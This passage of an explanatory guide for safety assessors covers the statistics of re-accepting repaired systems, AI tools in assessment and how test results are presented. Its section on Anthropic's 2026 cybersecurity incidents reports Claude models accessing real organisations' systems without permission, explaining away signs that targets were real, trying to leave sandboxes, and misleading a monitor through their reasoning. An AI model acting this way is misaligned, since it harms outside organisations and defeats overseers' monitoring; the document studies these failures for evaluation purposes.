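Slow recovery can be a correct response to the evidence. In the earlier example, two assessors expected a system to fail 0.1 percent of the time and then saw one failure in 100 trials. She had the equivalent of 10,000 earlier trials behind her belief and he had 100, so her estimate rose to 0.11 percent and his to 0.55 percent. Suppose the system stays as it is and completes *n* further trials without a failure. They return to their old estimate when

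first assessor: 11 / (10,100 + *n*) = 0.001, so *n* = 900

second assessor: 1.1 / (200 + *n*) = 0.001, so *n* = 900.

The number is the same because each assessor's original belief was equivalent to a record with one failure per 1,000 trials. Whatever the size of that record, new trials leave its average unchanged only if they also contain one failure per 1,000. After one failure, the assessors therefore need 1,000 new trials in total, including the 100 they have already seen. In general, someone who expected a failure rate of *m* and then sees *k* failures needs *k*/*m* new trials in total to return to the original estimate. An assessor who had expected one failure in 10,000 uses would need 10,000 trials after one failure.

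However, getting back to the old estimate is a poor condition for accepting the system again, because a system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has only a 41 percent chance of completing 900 trials without a failure. The second assessor, who had rejected the system, needs only about 120 failure-free trials to lower his probability that it is unsafe from 16 percent to below his 5 percent threshold.

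### When the repair changes the system

Trials run before a repair tested an earlier version of the system, so an assessor can count each one as a fraction of a new trial. If the first assessor counts them at 1 percent, her 10,100 trials and 11 failures become 101 trials and 0.11 failures. Her estimated failure rate is still 0.11 percent, but one failure in the next 100 trials would raise it to 0.55 percent, compared with 0.12 percent if she had counted the old trials in full.

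She would now need only nine failure-free trials to return to 0.1 percent, because she has discounted the failure along with the successes. Knowing less about the system should not make it easier to accept, so she needs a criterion based on the chance that the repaired system is unsafe.

Developers who dismiss the failure as a problem with the old version can legitimately still cite that version's 10,000 successes only if the repair changed nothing else. In conventional software, a developer can sometimes show that a change affects only one function, but retraining a learned system can change its response to any input.

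Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the repaired system has a fault, old or new, that makes it fail on 2 percent of uses, and that without such a fault it fails on 0.1 percent. She needs 82 representative trials without a failure to bring the chance of a fault below 5 percent. If the developer cannot explain the original failure, she may start at 50 percent, and would then need 154 trials. A fault that caused failures less often would take many more.

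### A procedure for accepting a repaired system

An assessor can turn this reasoning into four steps.

1. **Establish the cause.** The developer should reproduce the failure in the old version, change one suspected factor at a time, and show which change makes the failure disappear.
2. **Test the whole class of failure on unseen cases.** If only one use in 1,000 involves the kind of input that caused trouble, 900 ordinary trials will contain about one such input and say almost nothing about the repair. The assessor needs new cases of that kind, which the developer has not used in making the repair. If the system gets through 300 of them without a failure, its failure rate on such cases is probably below 1 percent.
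3. **Check for new faults.** The assessor should run both versions on the same ordinary cases and examine those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A developer might cure a classifier's misses by making it flag more scans. If false alarms rose from 5 to 12 percent of healthy scans, the doctors in the earlier example would get about 119 per 1,000 scans instead of 50.
4. **Set the return criterion before seeing the results.** It should state the number of cases, the comparator and the highest acceptable number of failures. Otherwise, both the developer and a hostile assessor can choose whichever comparison suits them.

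### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

A series of incidents at Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard each step can be. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations while their hacking ability was being tested. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had begun searching its records a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

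Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic concluded that the models' written reasoning alone had not justified such strong claims about what they believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which models explained away signs that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

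Much of the new evidence came from taking points in the original records, editing what the models saw, and re-running them from there, which is the kind of test the first step requires. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's system in about 69 percent of unedited re-runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and what remained was mostly harmless browsing. An explicit instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. This model evidently responded to whether it had permission rather than to whether the target was real.

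The re-runs also weakened the case for optimism. When re-run from the point where it had originally stopped, the newest model stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time, so the result that reassured Anthropic in July was probably lucky.

Anthropic found no definitive root cause in training for the biased reasoning, which was worst in Claude Mythos 5. It did conclude that it had made a mistake by removing some exercises from that model's training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5 as released.

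Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes stronger isolation, a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and new rules for outside testers. Before each test, the testers must verify that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and state the task's limits as instructions. Cybersecurity tests resumed under these rules more than a week before Anthropic published its revised diagnosis. Resuming them was defensible, since a sealed environment protects outsiders whatever the model's inclinations, but these changes did not repair the model itself.

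To test the class of failure, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted area, and in another the model could not finish its task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in. The rates for eight models were:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
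|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its most recent models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. But on severely harmful actions they did worse than four of the other models, including Opus 4.7, which had caused one of the real incidents. Anthropic warns against ranking the models precisely, because the results depend on details of its automated tester, which is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, a reader could call a result of 33 percent either a large improvement or alarming.

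The newer models do not seem to have improved through training for the test, since Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents. Anthropic has since made the simulations a standard part of its pre-release testing, so anyone judging a later model will need new simulations.

The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had written that some or all of the situation was fake, and in these tests they were right, so it is unclear what the rates imply about real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the same question after a separate incident in July. In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people in nine of the institute's 43 test runs.

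*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of that incident, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a simulation is also ambiguous. Newer models did better in both Anthropic's and the institute's tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have helped, while the institute could not rule out that the models had recognised a test.

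Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. One monitor, which reviews records after the fact, flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions without access to the model's reasoning but only about 1 percent with it, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real misled the monitor too. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

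Outsiders could verify parts of this account. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can compare the model's reasoning with the company's description of it. The institute's work is stronger evidence for the diagnosis, because the institute ran its own experiments on a different incident and found similar faults in the model's reasoning. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. But the public cannot repeat Anthropic's search of 481 million records for further incidents, or inspect the training that the company blames.

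Outsiders had less evidence for judging whether the newer models were safer. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR checked its ability to do AI research, but not whether it respected limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of misalignment risk on Anthropic's own report. The UK institute had the most relevant experience, but Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An assessor deciding whether to accept Mythos 5.1 could ask an outside team to write new tasks with no permitted solution, and agree on a maximum rate of harmful actions before running the model.

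## Using AI tools during an assessment

Assessors often face more material than one person can read closely. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. An assessor can use an AI tool to search such material, summarise it or look for gaps in the argument, but she then has to decide when to follow the tool's advice.

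The best evidence on how working assessors use such advice comes from financial auditors, who sometimes get advice from their own firm's specialists or software that conflicts with the claims of the company they are auditing.

### Auditors who doubted the AI and believed the client

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors discount evidence because an AI system produced it. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the design and the amounts. In the study, 170 audit seniors from the Big 4 accounting firms, with four years' experience on average, imagined auditing a bank that had set aside money for loans its customers might not repay.

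The audit firm's analysis implied that the bank had set aside too little and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the property that secured the loans. The firm had used three price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. Some participants read that the firm's human specialists had produced the analysis, and others read that its AI system had. The evidence was otherwise identical, and the firm approved of both sources.

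The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property. In one version it applied market data in a uniform way, and in the other its staff used their own judgement and a mix of methods. The bank's managers wanted no correction. On average, auditors proposed these corrections:

| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
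| Uniform method using market data | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Staff judgement | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

In the top row, auditors proposed 71 percent of the possible correction when the evidence came from people and 40 percent when it came from AI. The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance.

Distrust of the tool therefore made auditors more lenient towards the bank. When an auditor sets the AI's evidence aside, the main figure left is the one management prefers. Auditors thought better of the bank's evidence when its method was uniform, whether or not their own firm's analysis came from AI. But this better opinion clearly led to smaller corrections only when that analysis came from AI. The uniform method deserved little credit, since the bank could have changed the value of every loan's collateral by swapping one index.

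The result is less certain than the amounts suggest. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With those auditors included, the apparent influence of the bank's method on how auditors treated the AI could be due to chance. Only 4 percent of participants had worked with AI on an audit, so most may have been reacting to its unfamiliarity.

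The same thing could happen in a safety review. Suppose an assessor gives an X-ray classifier a 4 percent chance of being unsafe and will accept up to 5 percent. An AI tool then warns her that the developer left blurred scans out of the test. If such a warning is five times as likely for an unsafe classifier as for a safe one, her estimate should rise to about 17 percent. If she distrusts the tool and treats the warning as only 1.2 times as likely, her estimate stays just under 5 percent and she accepts the classifier. If the tool had found something reassuring, the same distrust would have made her too strict.

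### What changes how much auditors rely on AI

Auditors may discount AI less when they can see the reasons for its conclusion. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers a similar case about an insurer that might have set aside $28 million too little for claims. The dispute was about how much people would drive after the pandemic. Each manager got a brief memo from either the human specialists or the AI system, and some got an extra section on the factors behind the forecast.

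With the brief memo, managers proposed corrections of $12.76 million when the evidence came from the AI and $19.20 million when it came from human specialists. With the detailed memo, they proposed $16.66 million and $15.74 million. The gap closed partly because the extra detail made managers less willing to rely on people, although neither the rise for the AI nor the fall for the specialists was clearly larger than chance would produce. Commerford and Holman suggest that auditors who have little to examine fall back on a simple cue, such as whether the source is human. An assessor who receives a warning without reasons should therefore ask for them before dismissing it. But no participant saw a detailed memo with a wrong conclusion, so the experiment does not show whether detail helps people recognise bad advice.

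Auditors may also prefer a tool that keeps learning, at least when the future is hard to predict. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023), 100 auditors considered an oil and gas company's valuation of a patent. Their firm's software disagreed with the valuation, implying a correction of up to $10.5 million. When forecasts of gas prices diverged widely, auditors proposed a correction of $6.59 million if the software used learning algorithms and $4.97 million if its algorithms were fixed. When the forecasts were steadier, they proposed $5.74 million with learning algorithms and $6.73 million with fixed ones.

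Neither of those differences is statistically clear on its own, but a second experiment, with 145 business graduates recruited online, also found more reliance on learning algorithms under high uncertainty. A safety agency has reason to be wary of this preference, because if a tool keeps changing, the agency's last test may no longer reflect how it performs.

Having to justify a decision seems to affect reliance in more than one way. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) asked 410 members of the public to estimate the value of a house, with advice from an estate agent or an algorithm. Some were deciding whether to sell, and others were filling in a loan application that a lender would check. Some participants also read that 90 percent of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

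For the loan application, the accuracy figure raised the average weight people gave the estate agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79, but barely changed the weight they gave the algorithm's (0.72 without the figure, 0.70 with it). Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10 percent of cases in which an algorithm errs. Yet without the figure, people gave the algorithm more weight for the loan application than for the sale (0.72 against 0.53), apparently because it seemed objective. An assessor who expects criticism might likewise use a tool because it looks impartial, without good evidence that it is accurate.

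This was a mild form of accountability, since no lender actually checked the estimates. Accountability may affect auditors differently. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research in which people discounted algorithms more when the risk of an inspection was high. They also cite an experiment in which auditors who heard second-hand about specialists' errors discounted AI evidence more than human evidence.

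Some auditors may resist AI because it makes their own skills seem less valuable. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026), Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues describe two experiments with highly experienced auditors, who mostly ranked data analysis and IT among their weakest skills. Some wrote about their weakest skill and others about their strongest before judging a client's assumption that made an asset look too valuable. A human specialist criticised the assumption in the same way in every version of the task, but relied more heavily on AI in some.

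Auditors who had written about their weakest skill, but not those who had written about their strongest, discounted the specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent. Discounting the advice again led auditors to accept more of what management wanted. Moone (2026), in *Study*, adds that the researchers recruited participants through Dutch audit firms and training events, and that some auditors in the second experiment wrote about their commute instead. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave more weight to AI-based advice than this neutral group did.

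This remedy takes only a few minutes of writing, but it may make auditors more willing to follow AI without making them better at telling when it is right. In all of these auditing experiments, the firm's evidence was meant to be sound, so more reliance looked like an improvement. If the AI had been wrong, the same exercise could have done harm. A safety agency should test the exercise with both good and bad AI advice before adopting it.

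Some evidence suggests that AI helps real audits. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* reports that offices that adopted AI gave more accurate opinions on clients' internal controls and ability to stay in business. This is a field study of offices, not an experiment on auditors, so it doesn't show how individual auditors treated the tool's advice.

### Following the tool when it is wrong

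Automation bias includes errors of commission, such as repeating a tool's false claim that a test covered infants, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem that the tool did not flag. According to *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a systematic review of software that advises doctors found that wrong advice leads to errors of commission. The review also found that it matters how the software presents its advice and how much effort users put into checking it.

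Auditors can be just as uncritical of human specialists. Commerford and Holman describe research in which auditors scanned specialists' memos for the conclusion, or failed to test the data and assumptions behind it. Auditors would be tempted to treat similar memos from an AI tool the same way. But the West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice in the easier trials, and the Dutch civil servants showed no sign of deferring to an algorithm.

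In a qualitative study, Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that audit firms were prepared to deal with automation bias and loss of skill by controlling how staff use AI tools and training junior auditors. However, a firm's precautions do not show how many errors its staff still miss.

Errors of omission are harder to notice, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look. Suppose a safety case makes 300 claims, 15 of them faulty, and a tool flags 80 percent of the faulty claims and 10 percent of the sound ones. It will flag about 40 claims, of which 12 are faulty. An assessor who examines only the flagged claims will miss three faulty ones among the other 260. If she also checked 30 of those 260 at random, she would have only a 31 percent chance of finding any of the three. She would do better to examine the unflagged claims that matter most to her verdict.

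### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models found some real faults, but they also invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still needed. The models they tested, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are far less capable than those released since, so the study is poor evidence of what a current model can do. The numerical scores also measured how coherent, useful and informative each review was, so a review could score well and still miss a fatal flaw.

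Liu and Gao ran a more revealing test in 2026. They took pairs of functions (short pieces of a program), one with a known security flaw and the other with that flaw fixed. They asked language models to decide whether each function was safe, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code without running it. They falsified some of the notes, either by describing a protective check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or by describing an existing check as missing or ineffective (a false alarm).

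False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75 percent of the flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64 percent when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms improved its judgement of the repaired functions, from 67 to 79 percent correct, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a replication with seven other models, false assurances clearly reduced how many flaws four of them detected, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not clearly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations that Liu and Gao tested.

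The DeepSeek model could recognise most of the false assurances but often did not check them. While auditing, it disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in 28 percent. When asked only to check the notes against the code, it rejected 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, detection rose from 64 to 82 percent, but the gain on new functions was smaller and could have been due to chance. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, then audited the function using a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. For a second model, detection rose from 78 to 84 percent, which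 could have been due to chance.

The checking step also rejected 45 percent of the true concerns in the notes, so an assessor should not let it delete warnings before she has seen them. Most of the configurations ran without extended reasoning, and none used the strongest current models, so a better reviewer may make fewer of these errors. But the pattern is worrying for safety cases because they consist mainly of assurances, and a reviewer that checks alarms but accepts assurances would be weakest on most of the document.

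A model's stated trust in a source is a poor guide to how it weighs evidence. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared models' stated trust with their choices. In mid-2024, eight models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. But when the models were shown ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm and had to bet on one or the other, most favoured the algorithm, often even when it had been right half the time and the expert 90 percent of the time.

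When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, the average ratings were close to neutral and the bets followed past performance much better. The models now favoured algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets, the reverse of the earlier inconsistency. An agency that measures such a bias in one version of a tool cannot assume the next version has it.

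### Whether people and models miss the same faults

An AI reviewer is most valuable if it finds faults that human reviewers miss. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Liu and Gao measured this, and there are reasons to expect AI and human reviewers to miss some of the same faults. Models learn from human writing, including its blind spots. Both kinds of reviewer also depend on what the developer put into the safety case. If the developer used a similar model to write the case, the AI reviewer may also be biased towards arguments in its own style.

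The material an AI reviewer reads can also mislead it, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. An agency could therefore give its AI reviewer the raw test records before the developer's account of them.

To measure the overlap, an agency can plant faults in copies of old safety cases and see who finds them. Suppose it plants 60 faults. Assessors working alone miss 18 of them, or 30 percent, and the tool misses 12, or 20 percent. If their misses were independent, the number that both missed would be about

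60 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3.6.

Suppose the tool also misses nine of the faults that the assessors miss. Using it still halves the number of missed faults, but it helps much less than you would expect from the two separate miss rates. Even this gain depends on assessors believing the tool when it is right, and the auditors often did not.

An assessor who reads the tool's findings first may miss more of the same problems the tool missed, because she may look less carefully where it found nothing. The agency should therefore measure her performance both with and without the tool.

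### A procedure with seeded faults

Planted faults, usually called seeded faults, also let an agency measure what a tool misses before relying on it. The agency could proceed as follows:

1. Someone who will not take part in the test plants faults of several kinds in copies of unpublished safety cases. They might delete a hazard, cite a test that nobody ran, change a figure so that it no longer matches its source, or stretch a claim beyond its evidence. They also leave some sound cases unchanged, to measure false alarms.
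2. The agency runs the tool and counts its misses for each kind of fault. A tool that finds 48 of 60 faults has an estimated miss rate of 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 32 percent. The average can also hide a serious weakness. The tool may have found all 45 faults of other kinds but only three of the 15 deleted hazards.
3. Assessors then review practice cases with reports from the tool that the agency has altered. It adds false assurances and false warnings to some reports, and removes correct findings from others. The results show how often assessors repeat a false statement, miss a fault the tool did not mention, or dismiss a correct warning.
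4. In a real review, the assessor reads the most important parts of the case before she opens the tool's report. She asks the tool for the passage behind every assurance as well as every warning, and checks it in the original document.
5. If she dismisses a warning, she writes down the evidence against it. "The tool is often wrong" is not enough, because dismissing the warning leaves the developer's claim in place.
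6. The agency repeats the test whenever the supplier changes the tool, with new faults that the supplier has not seen.

The miss rate can also be used to make a rough estimate of how many faults remain in a real case. If a tool that catches 80 percent of seeded faults finds 16 real ones, the case probably contained about 16/0.8 = 20, so about four remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones. They are often harder to find, because whoever plants a fault has to think of it first. If the real faults were mainly missing hazards, and the tool finds only one in five of those, the case would have contained about 80 faults.

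## Presenting evidence and organising the review

An agency usually has to work with the evidence a developer submits, but it can decide how to present that evidence to its assessors and in what order they examine it. These choices can raise or lower assessors' trust in every system, or help them tell good systems from bad ones.

To find out which of these a new practice does, an agency has to try it on both good and bad systems. Suppose its assessors now accept 70 percent of good systems and 40 percent of bad ones, and it tries three new layouts for test results:

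| | Good systems accepted | Bad systems accepted | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current layout | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Layout A | 85% | 60% | 0.78 |
| Layout B | 50% | 22% | 0.77 |
| Layout C | 80% | 25% | 1.52 |

Layout A makes assessors more lenient and layout B makes them stricter, but only layout C helps them tell the systems apart. An experimenter who had tested only good systems would have chosen layout A. Layout A or B could still correct the assessors' average error, but only if the agency already knew its direction and size.

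### Measures against algorithm aversion

Much of the research on changing people's trust in algorithms has looked for something like layout A. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, there is about a 56 percent chance that a random person who received one of these measures would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who did not. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to a chance of about 65 percent.

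These figures show that people became more willing to use algorithms, but not that they became better at rejecting bad ones. Capogrosso and colleagues particularly recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of describing the task in more objective terms. A developer could do both for a dangerous product. The first also resembles the message that swayed the Polish regulators so strongly, which told them that other offices had already made a change.

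Other measures have the same limitation. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 people, who used financial and healthcare algorithms more when these carried a "learning" label. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people recruited online predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They chose the model more often if they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, while graphs of how it reached its predictions made no clear difference. Using the model more was sensible because it was usually better than the participants, but an assessor does not know in advance whether the system she is reviewing is good.

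### Accuracy figures

A few numbers can help people compare systems if they know what the numbers mean. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 German-speaking members of the public to imagine choosing an image-recognition system for a company, so they were judging systems, as an assessor does, rather than taking advice. One system scored 99 percent on a measure that a system could inflate by memorising the data, but 80 percent on validation data. The other scored 95 and 90 percent. After reading an explanation of the two measures, people rated the second system about 0.6 points more trustworthy on a six-point scale.

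Half of the participants also compared two systems with equal accuracy figures, using a map of the images on which each system was uncertain. They preferred the system that was uncertain where this made sense, such as on badly written digits. But that system also had far fewer uncertain images, and of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 had looked at the number of uncertain points and 29 at whether the labels made sense. Judging by the number of uncertain points would favour a system that under-reports its uncertainty.

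An overall accuracy figure is less useful for deciding whether to follow a system in a particular case. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans recruited online to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Some participants saw an AI's predictions, which were right 80 percent of the time. Telling participants this figure raised the odds that they followed the AI by about 32 percent when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. The second increase could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the figure helped participants spot the AI's errors.

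None of these experiments showed people a margin of error or how well experts did on the same cases. A margin of error is useful because 19 correct answers out of 20 and 1,900 out of 2,000 both give a score of 95 percent, but the first score is much less certain. A human baseline has to come from the same cases as the system's score, since otherwise a developer can easily choose cases on which humans did badly.

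### Confidence scores and results by type of case

Many machine learning systems can attach a confidence score to each output. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether such scores help people decide when to follow an AI. In the experiment, 72 people recruited online made 40 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, with a bonus for each correct answer and a penalty for each wrong one. Some participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people, which closely matched its real accuracy.

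People who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. Without scores, they switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores improved when people relied on the AI, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. A warning that the AI is unsure is of little use to someone with no better source of information, so an assessor who sees a low score should check the original document instead of relying on her own guess.

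Behzad and colleagues found a small benefit. They gave some participants the AI's confidence in each prediction and others its accuracy on similar people. The average scores were:

| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

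The last two groups did clearly better than people without AI. However, the researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these errors so that the extra information correctly indicated low confidence in four cases and misleadingly indicated high confidence in the other four. Participants who saw either kind of extra information followed the AI less often than other participants when it was wrong with low confidence, but more often when it was wrong with high confidence. Before showing confidence scores to assessors, an agency should therefore check how often the system is right when its score is 90 percent.

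Some researchers alter an AI's confidence scores to get better decisions. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), a 2022 study found that people could become more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it was. The 2025 paper also improved decisions by adjusting accurate scores using prospect theory, which holds that people misjudge probabilities in predictable ways. Altered scores might suit someone who only has to accept or reject advice, but an assessor who has to report the probability that a system is unsafe needs the accurate one.

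### Explanations

Developers often explain a system's output, for example by marking the part of a scan that most influenced it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. Its comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations included 7,706 people. On average, explanations improved people's performance only a little, and no type of explanation was clearly better than another. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

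Explanations can increase acceptance of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deception with an AI's help. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their scores because the AI was right 87 percent of the time, while people alone were right only 51 percent of the time. With a worse AI, the same explanations would have done harm.

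In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 49.8 percent of answers right after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that about 200 people were equally confident with and without explanations.

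Too much detail can also be unhelpful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a study in which showing users every step of a language model's work made them more critical but overloaded them, and did not improve their results. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations help mainly when people learn the correct answers afterwards, which assessors rarely do.

### Longer answers

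A long answer can seem more reliable than a short one without being so. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans recruited online to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. They measured discrimination as the chance that a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

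In a second experiment, 179 of these people saw explanations of three lengths. For one of the models, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words, and the shortest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but discrimination was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

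People also judged an answer much less likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". But in the experiment, the wording did not depend on how sure the model was. To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two matched by chance. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than with ordinary explanations. However, this is a simulation, and people's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

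The study used old models, but it is mainly evidence about readers. If assessors respond as those readers did, a developer could gain their confidence by answering each query with ten pages. An agency can limit the length of answers and require each one to begin with the claim, the evidence for it and how sure the developer is.

### Disclosing strengths and limits

The evidence is mixed on whether people judge a system better when they know its weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in Britain who were not chosen for medical expertise. Each participant looked at an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions and rated how accurate each one was and how much they trusted it. The most accurate participants earned a bonus.

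Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's assessments, and three other groups saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no clear difference. The group that learned about the weakness rated individual cases differently from the group that saw no examples, but the effect on calibration was inconsistent. When the researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's real performance, these two groups differed clearly on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy.

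The cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. Which of five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, and the reading explained a further 3 percent. Part of the 31 percent may be an artefact, because even if everyone gave the same rating to every case, the ratings of those who saw a worse set would match the AI's performance less well. The sets explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

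Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, since participants never learned which of the AI's assessments were correct.

A fixed warning may do even less. *CRiDiT* (2026) reports a small test of software that tracks users' trust, in which a fixed warning had almost no observable effect. Users' trust did not change on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system got worse. The researchers chose when to intervene rather than intervening at random, so the test cannot show which interventions work. Still, an agency would do better to state a limitation beside the result it affects than in a general statement at the front of the file.

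### A misleading results page, rewritten

Suppose the developer of the X-ray classifier submits the following summary:

> The system was 94.9 percent accurate on 5,000 chest X-rays, compared with 85 percent for radiologists in published research. Its average confidence was 97 percent. The heat map shows how the system found a collapsed lung that is easy to miss.

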